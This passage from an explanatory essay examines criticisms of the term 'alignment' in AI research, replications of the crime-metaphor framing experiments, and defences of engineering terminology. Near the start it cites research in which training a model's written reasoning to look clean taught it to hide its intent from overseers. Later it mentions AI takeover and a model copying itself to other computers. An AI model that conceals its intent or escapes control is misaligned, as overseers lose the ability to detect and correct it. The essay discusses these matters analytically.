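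Another example from Jha and colleagues has more evidence behind it. Developers can train a model so that the reasoning it writes out contains nothing objectionable. This pleases users, but Jha and colleagues cite research in which such training taught a model "to hide its intent", so overseers who read its reasoning would miss the warning signs.

They conclude that no single ideal could unite all three, since a measure that advances one may set back another. This doesn't follow. A heavier car may protect its passengers better but use more fuel, and a buyer can still have one idea of a good car that includes both safety and fuel economy. The examples do show that somebody has to decide how much each ideal matters, and calling a model "more aligned" doesn't reveal how they decided.

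Jha and colleagues also point out that "alignment" can hide disagreements about facts as well as moral choices. Almost nobody wants AI to take over, so people who put little effort into preventing it mostly think it is unlikely. Evidence might settle that disagreement.

They make five recommendations to researchers:

- Don't confuse a disagreement about policy with a disagreement about the scope of a science.
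- Acknowledge differences of method, such as how much speculation is acceptable.
- State what is being aligned and with what. Conferences should sort papers and choose reviewers accordingly.
- Use qualified terms, such as "preference alignment", for the stand-ins that experiments measure, and separate sources of harm, such as biased data and malicious use.
- Explain to policymakers and the public that people use "alignment" for different things.

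The last of these affects regulation. An official worried about bias might order an alignment audit and receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers, because the word is correctly used for both concerns.

### Does a metaphor change how people reason?

The critics assume that a word can influence how people think about a problem. The best-known evidence comes from the experiments about crime in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). The researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others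 proposed social reforms. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online. Changing a single word in the report's first sentence still made a difference, with 71% of those who read "beast" proposing enforcement, against 54% of those who read "virus". Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference. In the fourth experiment, people chose what to investigate further, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. This difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end, which suggests that the metaphor had worked by influencing how people read the rest of the report. In a sequel, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the two researchers offered people a list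 of solutions and again found an effect.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version in which crime was "a problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

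Steen and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 people because their first three, with about 250 each, might have missed a small effect. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five solutions on the list had changed. People rated neighbourhood watch programmes as leaning slightly towards enforcement in 2011, but towards reform by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reanalysed Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment and ran a new one, counting the programmes as reform and looking only at people's first choices. In both experiments, the beast version increased support for enforcement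 by about 5 percentage points.

The earlier result was not very secure because it depended on how researchers classified one answer, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment with 521 people and only two solutions, police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap between Republicans (70.7%) and Democrats (48.8%) was larger, at 21.9 points, although the researchers had reported in 2011 that a metaphor could matter more than party.

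A German study of 115 people had a similarly uncertain result. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the expected difference when they left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The difference was not statistically significant when they counted those answers as the original study had, but they still described the replication as successful.

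These experiments suggest that a metaphor may shift a few people's first reactions, probably by much less than the original 18 points. They only weakly support the claim that one word has misled a whole field. The participants spent a few minutes on an invented city, whereas AI researchers use "alignment" for years. That repetition might strengthen the effect, although the researchers' expertise might weaken it.

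None of the experiments tested AI terms. Researchers could test the objection directly by describing the same chatbot fault to three groups of officials or engineers, calling it a misalignment to one group, a bug to another and an injustice to the third, and asking each who should decide how to fix it. If "alignment" hides moral choices, the group that read "misalignment" should be more willing to leave the decision to technical staff.

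### Whether the word pushed ethics aside

Smart and colleagues show that many papers on value alignment contain little discussion of values, but they don't compare these papers with similar ones that use another word. Their finding therefore doesn't establish that the name causes the field to neglect ethics.

In a 2022 study that Jha and colleagues mention, Abeba Birhane, one of Smart's co-authors, and others reviewed papers from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI. They checked whether each paper considered that a system might affect some groups more than others, and called for more attention to such effects. The comparison is rough, but if researchers can neglect the people a system affects even in a field named after ethics or fairness, a different name for alignment might not have helped much.

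Some technical papers, such as the InstructGPT paper, also discuss the choice of target openly, so using the word "alignment" doesn't prevent that discussion. Later use of the word fits the critics' account better, because companies and newspapers could repeat it without discussing the choice.

### In defence of the engineering word

Engineering language can bring moral choices into the open, because a program needs a definite rule. Kim and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Hooker and Williams that combines total benefit with the position of the worst-off. Other researchers developed the model further for kidney exchanges. Suppose one plan arranges ten transplants but leaves out a patient who is very hard to match, while another arranges nine and includes her. A committee might avoid saying how it weighs her claim against the extra transplant, but once a program's designers publish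 its rule, doctors and patients can dispute it.

A definite target also makes failure testable. OpenAI can count how often a model breaks the company's written standard, and outsiders can check the count if they have the standard and the conversations. Nobody could count failures against a general wish that AI should be good. But the test only shows whether a system meets the standard, not whether the standard is a good one. Tay, for example, would have passed a test of how well it imitated its users. A precise score may also make a badly chosen target look more respectable.

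Some researchers defend "alignment" as neutral about which target to choose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 claim by Leike and colleagues that their method was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as someone supplied enough feedback. In a later paper, OpenAI likewise assumed that researchers could prevent the worst outcomes from very capable systems without first solving hard philosophical questions about values. This division of labour is reasonable, because people who disagree about religion or taxes may all want a system that follows its instructions and doesn't deceive its operators.

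The word "alignment" is less neutral in use than in its definition. Most people hear "aligned" as praise, whatever the target is. A chatbot that served a dictator would be aligned with him, but few people would call it "aligned" without adding "with him". A neutral method also reflects the choices of whoever supplies the feedback, as happened with InstructGPT. Researchers can keep the word and avoid this problem by naming the target each time, as Jha and colleagues recommend.

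The last defence is that a shared word lets rival groups work together. Laclau thought that empty signifiers unite people with different demands, so the vagueness that critics complain about may be useful. Jha and colleagues agree that some projects serve more than one ideal. For example, removing harmful material from training data might please both people who worry about prejudice and people who worry about AI takeover, without making a model much less useful. Outside testing could also serve both groups if they agree on what to test.

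There is less evidence that the word has brought researchers together. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite work from their own field. Roytburg and Miller want to unify the two literatures, but Jha and colleagues think researchers first need to work out where their aims conflict.
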